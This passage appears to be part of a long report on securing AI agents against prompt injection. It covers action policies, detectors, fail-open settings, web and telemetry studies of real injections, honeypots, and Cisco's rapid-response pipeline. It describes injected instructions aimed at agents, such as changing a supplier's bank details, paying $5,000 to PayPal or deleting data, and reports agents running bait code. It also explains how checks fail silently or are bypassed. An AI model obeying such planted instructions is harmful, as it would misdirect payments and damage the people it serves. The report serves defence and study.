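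According to Arcjet's *Policy contract*, the developer and the security team divide the work. The developer adds a call to Arcjet just before the tool runs, with a label that names the action. The security team writes the policy for that label and can change it later without the developer releasing a new version of the application. For the supplier database in the inbox example, a policy with the label `supplier.updated` might contain this rule:

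```
deny contains "bank-details" if {
    input.values.field == "bank_account"
    not input.values.finance_approved
}
```

Both lines inside the braces must be true for the rule to fire, so it denies any bank account change that the finance department has not approved. The rule works the same way however the email is worded, and even if there was no attacker.

The rule takes the field to be changed from the model's tool call, but it has to take the approval from the company's own records. If the model could supply the approval, an attacker who controlled the model could too. In Arcjet's email example, the application takes the recipient from the model's call and the list of permitted recipients from the user's account. Arcjet also tells developers to take the identity of the responsible user from the application's server, never from the model.

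A developer can mark an input, such as an email's body, as local, and Arcjet's code then searches it for bank account numbers inside the customer's software. Arcjet receives the types of data found, their positions and a hash of the text, but not the text itself. An injection check, however, has to send the raw text to Arcjet's servers, which could rule it out for some confidential mail.

A denial from any live rule stops the action, while a rule in dry run only records what it would have done. New rules start in dry run, and according to Arcjet's *Agent guards*, a live rule needs at least one stored test before the team can publish it. The decision involves no language model unless the team adds a detector. Arcjet says a call to its servers typically takes no more than 20 to 30 milliseconds.

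A policy that is set up incorrectly can fail silently. If the developer mistypes the label, no policy applies and the tool runs. If the application never sends the name of the field, the first line of the rule above has no value and the rule does not fire. Policy authors can guard against this by marking the input as required, so that a live policy blocks any call without it. Even a correctly set up policy can be bypassed if the agent has an unguarded tool, such as one for running database commands, that can also change the bank details.

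Testing can also hide these mistakes. Models often refuse on their own to email bank details, so a tester who sees that nothing was sent may assume the policy blocked the email. Arcjet advises checking for a recorded decision. If there is none, the model declined and the policy never ran.

Even a correct policy permits harmful actions that satisfy its rules, such as a misleading email to an approved recipient. Arcjet lets rule authors combine policy with detection, using a rule that denies a destructive action only when an injection detector has also flagged the incoming message. A false alarm then blocks nothing unless the agent is about to do something destructive, but the rule stops an attack only if it meets both conditions.

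### Four methods on one inbox

Suppose the signature, classifier and judge described above each screen the email text, while the action policy guards the supplier database. Their designs suggest the following results for four emails.

| Email | Signature | Classifier | Judge | Action policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice with a line telling the assistant to change a supplier's bank details | Blocks | Probably blocks | Probably blocks | Admits the email, blocks the change |
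| The same attack in other words | Passes | Depends on training | Probably blocks | Admits the email, blocks the change |
| Honest supplier asking the company to update its bank details | Blocks | Uncertain | Passes | No effect unless the agent attempts the change |
| Invoice with a line that adds a false urgent payment to the summary | Passes | Depends on training | Probably passes | Passes |

The methods differ most clearly on the honest supplier's email. The signature blocks it because of its wording, while the judge passes it as an ordinary request between people. The judge would pass an impostor's email for the same reason if it were a conventional scam aimed at the staff, with no instructions for the assistant. The action policy covers that case too, because it requires approval for the change no matter who asked for it.

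No method in the table reliably stops the false summary. The action policy can't catch it because the agent makes no forbidden call, and Liu's results suggest that a judge asked about actions would almost always miss it. A classifier trained on similar attacks has the best chance of catching it, but may also raise false alarms.

The results also depend on where the product is installed. If the customer could install it only between the model and the tool, and it analysed only the call's parameters, the first three methods would have no email text to analyse.

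### What follows a verdict

If the product drops the flagged text, the agent can carry on. But the mail tool returned all twelve emails as one output, so flagging one could remove them all. The worker might then get a summary saying the inbox is empty, unless the software gave the agent the reason the text was missing. Screening each email separately would remove only the flagged one, but the product would need to detect where each email begins and ends.

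Stopping the task is safer but leaves the job unfinished. Microsoft says that when a checker blocks an action, Copilot Studio stops the agent and tells the user. The worker then knows something went wrong and can file the invoices by hand.

Redaction replaces part of the text and keeps the rest. In a CrowdStrike demonstration, a personnel tool returns employee records, and the MCP proxy masks all but the last four digits of each social security number. In the same demonstration, when the user looks up an employee by number, the proxy masks the number before it reaches the tool, so the tool searches for the masked version and returns an empty list. The agent would get the same result if the employee did not exist. Redaction suits personal data better than injections because the software has to know exactly which words to remove.

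The application can also ask a person to approve the action, or send the agent an explanation so that it can try something else. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* lists both among the options after a denial. Approval suits rare, high-stakes actions, such as a change of bank details. It works badly with a detector that raises many false alarms, because the person soon learns to approve everything. An explanation helps an agent correct a mistake, but when the sender of the text may be hostile, Arcjet advises a generic refusal, because details would show an attacker what to change.

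The last option is to only log the verdict. Security teams call this shadow mode when they run a detector on live traffic to see what it would have blocked. Arcjet calls it dry run and Microsoft calls it audit mode, and both recommend starting with it. As with Akamai's read-only mode, attacks go through until the team switches to blocking.

Customers should check what the counts in a product's dashboard mean. In CrowdStrike's *Get Started with AIDR for Agents*, "Reported" means that the product found a risk and allowed the text. "Alerted" means that a rule would have blocked the text, but the product was in report-only mode. "Blocked" means that the service returned a blocking verdict, which browser and MCP products enforce automatically. An application that calls such a service from its own code has to enforce the verdict itself. If the developer forgets that step, the log will show text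 as blocked even though the application let it through.

### When no verdict arrives

A security service can be slow or unavailable, so somebody has to decide in advance what the agent does when that happens. The agent can fail open, which lets the action go ahead unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks it. When Microsoft introduced outside checkers for Copilot Studio in a 2025 preview, the checker had one second to reply, and no reply counted as approval. CrowdStrike's instructions for Copilot Studio now describe a setting that lets the administrator choose.

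According to Arcjet's *Agent guards testing and reference*, a direct call to Arcjet fails open after two seconds by default, while its ready-made connections to agent frameworks fail closed. The makers of coding agents partly control this behavior, since Claude Code and GitHub Copilot continue if Arcjet's hook is slow or fails. Cisco's *Fail modes* recommends failing open on developers' laptops and failing closed in strict production systems, which is sensible if an outage on a laptop would interrupt work more often than it would let an attack through.

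Long texts, which are common in inboxes, are a particular problem. Arcjet warns that its server-side check for sensitive data can take up to three seconds on a text over 2 kilobytes, longer than the default two-second limit. A developer who calls the service directly and keeps the default could therefore send a long email out unchecked. CrowdStrike's service rejects content above a certain size, and Aembit's *CrowdStrike AIDR Content Security* notes that large tool outputs are the most common cause. Retrying the same content does not help. Aembit suggests limiting how many results a tool returns at once, which for the inbox would mean fetching a few emails at a time.

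## What attacks have been observed, and how are they found?

A signature needs a known attack to match, and a classifier needs examples to learn from. Vendors and researchers collect attacks by searching the public web, monitoring customers' traffic, running games in which people attack a model, and setting up decoys. Each method misses many attacks, so two careful collections can be very different.

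### Searching the public web

The best-documented collections of attacks come from the public web, which researchers can search without permission. Many use Common Crawl, a free archive that publishes a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google searched the archive for phrases typical of prompt injection. They then used Google's Gemini model to classify the suspicious text by its intent and by whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

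The later steps were necessary because most matches were harmless texts about prompt injection. Google does not say how many pages Gemini cleared or whether the reviewers checked any of them, so outsiders cannot estimate how many real injections Gemini missed.

Most of what remained was unsophisticated. Some site owners planted pranks, such as an instruction to change the AI's tone of voice. Others wanted AI summaries to include extra context, or assistants to recommend their business over its competitors. Some tried to keep AI agents away, one by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data or delete files. Google thought a typical file-deleting command was unlikely to succeed, and saw no significant use of the more advanced data-stealing methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Most injections seemed to come from individuals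 running experiments or playing jokes.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This figure has been widely cited, but Google did not publish the counts behind it. Chance alone could explain a 32% rise from 25 pages to 33, but would be unlikely to explain one from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that.

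Later reports suggest growing criminal interest. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection.

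### Counting injections

The web study by Khodayari and colleagues, published in the same month as Google's, does give counts. It covered about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as a company's website). Its list of phrases matched 27,860 times, and 12,075 of those matches (43%) were real injections.

Two reviewers separated the real injections by grouping matches that shared the same surroundings, identifying recurring harmless types such as tutorials and code examples, and inspecting the rest. They did not review matches in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page and that a browser does not display. Khodayari and colleagues counted all of these as real because such phrases have no ordinary use there. That is reasonable, but it raises the overall share of matches counted as real. Headers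 supplied 5,408 of the confirmed injections. About 30% of the remaining 22,452 matches were real, which is a better guide for anyone planning to search ordinary page text for the same phrases.

The 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million, across only 285 hosts. These counts are minimums, since the search could find only known phrases, and the rate isn't the one a particular agent would face. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even among fairly popular sites, so an agent that compares prices or screens job adverts probably meets more injections than one that reads the news.

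Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue servers connected to the internet, including some that no web page links to. This added 3,312 injections, for a total of 15,387 on 2,042 hosts. In this combined set, 54 templates account for 95% of cases.

That concentration comes partly from counting every injection, even when many are on the same site. One of the most common templates, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Four of the ten templates found on the most pages appeared on a single host each, and those four accounted for 2,811 injections. Another template appeared on 1,018 hosts, almost always once per host, which may mean that one operator or one piece of software placed it on all of them. A vendor could match most of the collection with a few dozen patterns, but many of the matches would be repeated injections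 on a few websites.

The injections were often old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the copies they could find from a year before, 66% already contained an injection. These pages tended to carry injections for longer than the short campaigns that threat feeds usually track. But the figure covers only pages that had an injection in October 2025, so it leaves out any that an attacker put up and took down before then. When the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections found in ordinary HTML elements were gone.

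### Who writes them

Website operators put 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material posted on someone else's platform, such as job adverts, and 1.8% were in comments and similar user contributions. The outsider in the inbox example is more like the commenters than the operators, because both the outsider and the commenters put instructions in a place that belongs to someone else.

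The researchers also labelled the 15,387 injections by aim. One injection can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim of the injection | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
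| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive. But site operators placed 78.4% of the injections in the collection, so even if all the others were disruptive, operators must have placed more than 5,500 disruptive ones on their own pages. The most common template is a request for random numbers. Many of these operators probably wanted to spoil the output of scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) rather than harm anyone's agent.

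An injection placed by a website's operator isn't necessarily harmless, since criminals can own websites too. But some pages contain well-meant instructions for machines. Unit 42's article on web injections, for example, opens with a directive telling AI agents not to follow the commands it describes or visit the addresses it lists. The directive resembles the helpful guidance that Google found on other sites.

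A narrower search found a similar mixture. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) reported that Signals Corps, which sells security for agents, scanned 217 million Common Crawl responses and found 7,959 sites sending headers addressed to AI agents, with only 30 injection attempts among them. According to IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*, one such header demanded a particular number and another the word "meow". A third told agents to run a command that downloads a legitimate security scanner. It came from AgentPwn, a research project that acts as a decoy for agents, so some of what the scan found had been planted by other researchers.

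A customer might reasonably want all of these injections blocked, whatever the motive, because an agent that obeys a prank still does its job badly. But when a threat intelligence vendor reports thousands of "attacks" from web scans, that count includes many injections by bloggers and publishers who object to scraping, and far fewer by people trying to steal something.

### What security companies see

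Vendors also collect attacks through telemetry, the data that their products send back from customers' systems. Unit 42's March 2026 report used telemetry from Palo Alto Networks, and its results differ from those of the Common Crawl studies. Irrelevant output was again the most common aim, at 28.6%, but attempts to destroy data came second, at 14.2%. Destructive commands appeared in only about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected. Unit 42 found 37.8% of its injections in plain, visible text, while Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 236 visible ones in total.

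Part of the difference comes from where each team looked. About half of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found were in HTTP headers, which Unit 42 does not include in its list of hiding places. Unit 42 also reports percentages without saying how many pages they are based on, so 14.2% could mean a handful of sites or thousands.

Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for hiding an injection or wording it persuasively, but it illustrates most of them with a single web page, an advert for military-style glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contains 24 separate injection attempts, all meant to make an AI that reviews adverts approve the scam. Whoever wrote the page had labelled some of the attempts by method. Across all the telemetry, 85.2% of the wording techniques were social engineering, in which the text claims authority or urgency. Just one injection appeared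 on 75.8% of pages.

The report describes 12 other cases by aim. Several aim to get money by telling an agent to buy running shoes, make a donation, sign the user up for a paid plan, or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. One site impersonates a betting company and asks to be recommended as the official source. Other sites contain instructions to praise a spa without criticism or label a job candidate extremely qualified. Unit 42 grades cases by aim, so it rates a hidden line that tells the reader's AI to delete its database as critical, although Google thought similar injections unlikely to work.

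Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten sites that the security company Forcepoint found through its own telemetry. It appeared in the same week as Google's study, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint searched for four phrases, two telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions and two addressing a language model directly. The aims ranged from stealing an access key and deleting what looks like a backup folder to making an AI credit the site's author and fill its summary with the word "cows". The site with the $5,000 PayPal request is also among Unit 42's cases.

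Sewani argues that the reuse of templates across sites points to organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found the same reuse in a much larger collection and say that their data does not show coordination. People copying a joke from one another would leave the same pattern, so the templates alone can't show whether the attacks were coordinated. Sewani does not report how many pages matched the four phrases before the selection was narrowed to ten.

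The main advantage of telemetry is that it covers places crawlers don't visit. Barracuda's email research, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, includes a phishing message with a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden text telling the inbox assistant to describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company's researchers found scripts on its own hosting platform containing instructions aimed at the systems Cloudflare uses to detect abuse. These scripts run on Cloudflare's servers, so a web search would probably not have found them.

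The weakness of telemetry is that somebody has to notice the attack. If the detector on the accounts department's inbox misses the outsider's line about bank details, the vendor's records will list the email as harmless. The vendor would learn otherwise only if the company later discovered the changed account, traced it to the email and reported it. Unless the vendor corrects for this, a collection built from a detector's alarms will fill up with the kinds of attack the detector already recognises. Customers can also limit what data leaves their systems, so a vendor may have the verdict on a text without the text itself.

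### From presence to harm

An injection on a web page can affect an agent only if the agent visits the page, its browsing tool passes on the part of the page that contains the injection, and the model follows the injected instructions. A tool that returns the readable text and discards the headers would remove about half of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' collection before they reached the model.

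Khodayari and colleagues tested that last step in 5,200 summarising trials. They chose 100 different injections at random from their collection and gave the page containing each one to 13 models in four forms: plain text, the original HTML, the raw server response including headers, and a snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. They read every answer.

The injection succeeded in 81 trials, or 1.6%. It succeeded most often in plain text, at 3.9%, probably because plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Across all four forms, small models followed the injection in 50 of 1,200 trials, and closed models, such as OpenAI's, did so in 5 of 800. Models failed to produce a usable answer in 654 trials, mainly because the HTML or the raw response was too long. These failures count as unsuccessful attacks, even though the page kept the model from finishing its task. Models mentioned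 the injection in 838 trials but still followed it in six of those.

This is the best available evidence on how well ordinary web injections work, but the 1.6% success rate could be too low or too high. The plain text and the HTML would not normally include anything from the headers, so some trials may have tested an injection that the model never received, which would make the rate too low. The rate could also overstate the risk to agents, because the models in this test had no tools, and changing a summary is far easier than getting an agent to spend money. The injections were mostly pranks and protests, so the rate is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker with a particular target could achieve.

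None of these collections shows what happened to an agent outside a test. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed success against ad-checking agents already in use, even though the scam advert was the most elaborate page it found. The scam may still have worked, because an advert that got through would look like any other approved advert, and the company running the review might never learn that its AI had been misled.

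Publicity for the findings has been less careful. Sewani did not test the ten injections on any model, yet a Forcepoint marketing page presents them as "working attacks". Freestone (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that Google and Forcepoint had reported attacks "being executed against production AI systems", but Google had reported text on websites and thought much of it unlikely to succeed. Readers of vendors' material should check whether "observed in the wild" means that someone found an instruction, that an agent read it, or that an agent acted on it.

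### Attacks without the usual phrases

All the large web studies began with lists of known phrases, so they could find only injections that look like earlier ones. Khodayari and colleagues list what their search would miss: injections in other languages, disguised or implied instructions, text inside images, and pages behind a login. A site can also show an injection only to visitors it identifies as AI agents and send the archive's crawler a clean page. The researchers chose phrase matching because running a trained detector over more than a billion pages would have cost too much.

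Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* describes an experiment by the research group Pandex on llms.txt files, which websites publish to guide AI agents. Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 outdated or mistaken references to software, including packages that did not exist and web addresses that anyone could register. It then published bait packages that notified it whenever someone ran them. The first notification arrived four minutes later, and Pandex says agents belonging to Fortune 500 companies were among those that ran its code.

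In a controlled test, Pandex asked agents to build a small project from a vendor's documentation. Two OpenAI models ran the bait at least 90% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a medium setting ran it 30% of the time. The installation notes the agents followed were ordinary but wrong, and contained no instruction meant to override the user's, so a search for injection phrases would have found nothing. Pandex also found one case in which somebody had already used the same weakness to distribute real malware.

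Signals Corps, Andrews's company, also checked llms.txt files in October and found two injection attempts among the responses of 113,457 sites. Pandex searched a smaller set for a different kind of attack and found hundreds of possible openings for it. By the definitions used here, that is a supply-chain attack rather than prompt injection, but it harms the same agents, and a buyer who relies on counts of injections would overlook it.

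### Games and contests

Games produce far more attacks than the web does. In Lakera's Gandalf, players try to talk a language model into revealing a secret password. Pangea, which CrowdStrike has since bought, also ran a public challenge. The attack collections that Check Point and CrowdStrike now advertise come largely from Lakera and Pangea.

Unlike web scans or telemetry, a game lets its operator see whether each attack worked, because a successful attack makes the model reveal the password. Players also try again after a failure, so the game can record how they revise an attack until it succeeds. A vendor can learn from this which wordings beat which defences, whereas web scans mostly collect static text that nobody has tuned against a defence.

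But the players are the model's own users, so their attacks are direct injections. The outsider in the inbox example cannot converse with the agent and has to write one message in advance, hide it among invoices, and hope it works on an assistant whose instructions are unknown. Players are also always trying to extract a secret, whereas only 13 of the 15,387 web injections were written to steal data, 9 of them by requesting the model's standing instructions. A detector trained mainly on game attempts could become very good at protecting passwords and still miss a line that quietly changes a summary.

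Players also face few of the risks that criminals do. Some contests pay cash prizes for beating the game, but an attack that wins a contest would not necessarily make money for a criminal.

Professional testers avoid some of these problems by attacking a product as it will run in practice. Google has internal teams that attack Gemini and a reward programme for outside researchers who report weaknesses. OpenAI's automated attacker, which produced the false resignation letter, serves a similar purpose. The attacks they find are more realistic than those from a password game, but they show only what could happen, not what criminals are doing.

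### Decoys

A honeypot is a fake system set up only to record who attacks it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so every contact is suspicious. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a honeypot that imitates Ollama, popular software for running language models on one's own computers. The honeypot runs no model, but it returns realistic replies to technical requests, and one version can also answer simple prompts, such as sums or requests to repeat a word.

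The researchers ran four of these decoys on the internet for 84 days, until 20 September 2026, with two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. The decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 network addresses. Most of the interactions came from automated programs that searched for servers and checked which models they offered. A smaller share were attack attempts, including efforts to install cryptocurrency miners, exhaust the server's resources, extract information and inject prompts.

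The raw total is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Half of the addresses sent at most two or three requests, while the busiest sent 63,690, more than a fifth of the total. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, and 8% contacted all four. A vendor that advertised "290,000 attacks observed" from such data would mostly be counting repeated requests from a few scanning programs.

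The decoys also record only people looking for exposed model servers to probe or exploit, which is not usually what a buyer of agent security wants to know about. An attacker who wants to redirect a supplier's payments would email the accounts department, and none of these four servers would receive the message. A decoy for that attack would need a believable inbox read by an agent, and its address would have to reach the attackers' mailing lists.

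Some researchers build decoys to catch AI agents that carry out attacks. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reviews these decoys, several of which plant injections that make an attacking agent reveal itself or abandon its task. Attackers can adapt by telling their agents how to spot decoys. One automated attack agent recognised open-source decoys 97% of the time when its instructions described the telltale signs, and 19% of the time when they didn't. If attackers use such agents widely, decoys will mostly catch careless attackers. Because these decoys target attacking agents, they add little to a collection of attacks on a customer's own agents.

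A decoy can also be placed inside the agent. Munirathinam's software adds fake tools, with names suggesting administrator powers, to the list that the model receives. The real application never needs them, so if the model calls one, it is probably following an injected instruction. Munirathinam claims 100% precision, reasoning that no harmless request would lead to such a call. That seems too strong, since a model can pick the wrong tool by mistake. The software also raises an alarm when a text merely mentions a fake tool's name, which a harmless developer manual might do.

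Even so, a call to a fake tool is better evidence than a suspicious phrase, because it shows that the model acted on something. It would also give the vendor a record of the text that led to the call, including wording that no detector had recognised. The method can catch only attackers who want what the fake tools seem to offer. The outsider in the inbox example needs the real supplier database, and the agent would change the bank details there without calling a fake tool.

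## How does a newly observed attack become a blocking rule?

After collecting an attack, a vendor must turn it into something its product can use and deliver the change to customers before they are protected. Most vendors describe this work in a sentence or two, but Cisco, whose product AI Defense filters the text going into and out of AI applications, has published a detailed account. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) follows a threat from the night Cisco's software finds it to the point where customers' filters block it.

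### Collecting reports each night

Every night the software collects material that appeared in the previous 24 hours. Swanda and colleagues list its automatic sources as new preprints on AI, security and language processing, along with security blogs, vulnerability databases and threat intelligence vendors. Analysts can add items by hand, and Cisco's researchers contribute their own. The software then removes duplicates and summarises the text.

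Much of this intelligence is therefore published research, and a technique can reach the product before anyone has used it against a company. Cisco's *AI Cyber Threat Intelligence Roundup January 2025* (2025) describes its contents as "third-party threat research efforts". Starting from papers is reasonable, since criminals can read them too. But Cisco promises continuous updates "with attack data" in its AI Defense data sheet, and buyers shouldn't assume that all of this data comes from real attacks.

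Vendors learn about attacks on customers from the filters, which send back each verdict and, where the customer allows it, the text they checked. Analysts regularly review what the filters caught and missed.

### Scoring

Cisco keeps a ranked list of the attack techniques and models it worries about most, and uses it to score each new item:

*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

*P* is the item's priority, from 0 to 5. *T* is the average priority of the techniques involved, and *M* is the average priority of the affected models or applications. *S* is the credibility of the source. *E* is the ease of implementation, which combines how susceptible models are to the attack, whether a signature could catch it, and whether anyone has published data or code for generating examples. Dividing by 3, the sum of the weights, gives a weighted average.

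Suppose a preprint describes the invoice attack from the inbox example. Cisco ranks indirect prompt injection as a high priority, so let *T* be 5. Let *M* be 4, and let *E* be 4 because the attacker needs only an email address. Cisco gives preprints a low credibility score, since nobody has peer-reviewed them and some are purely theoretical, so let *S* be 2. Then

*P* = (5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 3 ≈ 3.7

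The same attack from a highly trusted source, with *S* at 5, would score 4.7. Credibility counts as much as the technique, although Swanda and colleagues call the technique the primary factor.

A technique missing from the list receives the lowest score by default. If that score is 0, the preprint's priority falls to 2.0, so the formula ranks a new kind of attack below a variation on a familiar one. Analysts can correct for this by revising the list or adding priorities that last 30, 60 or 90 days, but someone has to notice the new technique first. Including signatures in *E* has a similar effect because it raises the priority of attacks that are easy to match. Cisco doesn't publish the threshold above which an item goes to an analyst.

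### Writing a signature

Items above the threshold go into a queue and the rest into an archive. When an analyst opens an item, a language model drafts a report on how the attack works, which models it affects, what skills it needs and whether a signature would suit it. The analyst checks the draft against the original source, looks for harmless text that might resemble the attack, and compares the attack with earlier ones that existing rules may already cover.

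A person then writes the signature in YARA, the tool for writing malware rules. For the invoice attack, an analyst might write:

```
rule bank_detail_change {
    strings:
        $reader = /\b(assistant|AI agent)\b/ nocase
        $action = /(change|update)(\W+\w+){0,5}\W+bank details/ nocase
    condition:
        $reader and $action
}
```

The rule matches only if the text mentions an assistant and asks for a change of bank details. Requiring both patterns keeps the rule from matching a legitimate supplier's request to update its bank details, but it would still match if the supplier signed the email "Accounts Assistant".

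Cisco tests for such mistakes by running the new set of signatures on every prompt it has stored and comparing the matches with those of the old set. The collection includes public datasets, generated attacks, translations and the customer prompts that Cisco is allowed to keep. The test will reveal the "Accounts Assistant" problem only if the collection contains enough ordinary business email. If a rule matched none of 3,000 harmless emails chosen at random, its false-positive rate on similar email would probably be below 0.1%, but the same result on 3,000 chatbot questions would be weak evidence about its rate on email.

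### Retraining the detector

The signature is a stopgap until a machine-learning model can learn the technique. Swanda and colleagues expect such a model to recognise more variations, but training it takes many examples, and a new technique may come with only a few. Cisco therefore adds the technique to a program that applies it to a stored list of harmful aims, producing large numbers of artificial attacks for training.

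The harmless examples are just as important. Swanda and colleagues note that labelling errors must be rarer than the false alarms the product can tolerate. If one harmless text in a hundred is mislabelled, the collection can't show whether the detector meets a target of one false alarm per thousand harmless texts. Cisco combines labels from several language models, signatures, the original sources and human reviewers, and sends the doubtful cases to people.

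### Shadow mode and gradual release

Security vendors have good reason to worry that their own updates will cause harm. Swanda and colleagues cite a 2010 McAfee update that locked up Windows XP computers after a false detection, and a 2012 Sophos update that made its antivirus software treat its own updater as malware.

Cisco never edits a released version of its filter. It installs each new version beside the old one, which still controls what customers' applications may do. For a new signature, engineers first compare matches on the stored prompts, then run the whole filter with the new rule in a test environment, and finally release it to customers in stages. Testing is fast and takes little compute because only the signatures have changed, so engineers can reuse the models' earlier scores.

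A new model goes through more steps, since retraining can change its verdict on any text. After tests on selected prompts, the threat intelligence team and the model's owners review the differences between versions and write signatures to correct systematic errors. The new version then runs in shadow mode on live traffic, and Cisco compares the detection rate, false-positive rate and share of text flagged. If Cisco can't see customers' prompts, it looks for jumps in the share of artificial or previously captured prompts that are flagged. This check may miss a problem that affects only one customer. Customers move to the new version gradually, and Cisco can return them to the old one immediately.

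Swanda and colleagues say a model update takes "several days to weeks". They don't give a typical time for a signature, although the main purpose of signatures is speed.

### The argument for speed

Cisco presents this system as a response to a weakness in all detectors. Swanda and colleagues argue that models often misjudge attacks unlike those in their training data. Setting a model to raise very few false alarms lowers its detection rate further, and replacing it is slow because each new version needs careful testing. They conclude that a vendor gains more from adapting quickly than from building the best possible detector at one moment. They compare this with malware defence, in which vendors can't promise immunity either, but watch for new threats and try to block each one before it spreads widely.

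This argument depends on how likely attackers are to reuse an attack. If criminals sent the same text at a steady rate for 60 days, a rule deployed after three days would be in place for 95% of the attempts. If the outsider wrote one email for one accounts department, the rule would arrive too late. The reuse of templates on public websites supports Cisco's case for common injections, but provides little evidence about attacks written for a single target.

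Swanda and colleagues go too far when they call rapid response "the only practical solution". The action policy for the supplier database would block an unapproved change of bank details without an update, even if the attack were new. Their survey of earlier work does mention one related design, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which applies ordinary software security principles to the system around the model. A customer can use both rapid response and action policies, and still needs detection for attacks such as the false summary.

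### What Cisco and Google publish

Swanda and colleagues report no detection rates, false-positive rates or response times for the system. They write that use by companies has "validated the platform's effectiveness" but give no results. Cisco must have some of these figures, because it uses them to decide whether to release a new version.

Cisco's blog post about the system gives one dated example. A preprint describing a technique that mixes several languages appeared on 9 April, and by 12 April Cisco had added detection logic for it to its runtime product. Cisco's *AI Cyber Threat Intelligence Roundup May 2024* (2024) lists this technique as university research, which dates the example to 2024. Three days is quick, but one example chosen by the vendor doesn't establish a typical time, and Cisco doesn't report how many attacks the new logic caught.

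The example also concerns prompts, not agents' actions. Chang (2026) presented the same process in *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* in February 2026, and said Cisco was still building a separate detection engine for threats to agents, covering tool calls and responses.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a process that applies more directly to the inbox example. Google reproduces each newly discovered attack, checks whether it is a duplicate, assigns it to a team and generates variants. For urgent threats, it can change a setting or block a text pattern while it retrains its models, much as Cisco uses signatures. It then runs simulated attacks against Gmail, Docs and other applications with and without each new defence. This is a good way to measure improvement, but Gavish doesn't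 publish the results. The only figure given, a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, describes Google's testing capacity and doesn't measure how many attacks its defences stop.

### Learning from one example

Anthropic's safety researchers and collaborators tested the central assumption before Cisco published its account. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a defence could stop new jailbreaks after observing a few similar ones that had succeeded. They used six jailbreak strategies against three models and gave each defence as few as one example per strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests.

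The best defence was a classifier, placed in front of the model, that the researchers retrained on the imitations. After one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions of those strategies, such as a different way of encoding the request, by a factor of more than 15. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

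The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. After retraining without them, 12% of attacks across both groups still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% after retraining with the full thousand. This supports the effort that Cisco and Google put into artificial data.

Regular expressions written by a language model also did well on the original strategies, cutting attack success more than 15-fold after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the classifier did. If the same holds for Cisco's hand-written rules, customers are quickly protected against copies of an attack but have to wait for the retrained model to be well protected against variants.

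Peng and colleagues used 2024 models and wrote the variants themselves, so they didn't test attackers who adapt to the updated defence. They also warn that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm. A jailbreaker who needs many conversations to get something useful may lose access before then, but the outsider needs only one altered bank account.

### Drift and entirely new attacks

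*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested how long a jailbreak detector stays useful, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts, with no further human labels, reduced the average share missed from about 4% to 0.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

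The result makes retraining look somewhat better than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates on a website where people shared and voted on them, and Piet and colleagues sampled the popular templates more often. The retrained detector caught 10% and 14% of two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from the data, counting only attacks that had made the model produce something harmful.

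A second method inserted known harmful questions into a suspected jailbreak and checked whether the model answered them. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. It works only after the model has replied, so it is better suited to finding new attacks for analysts than to blocking them.

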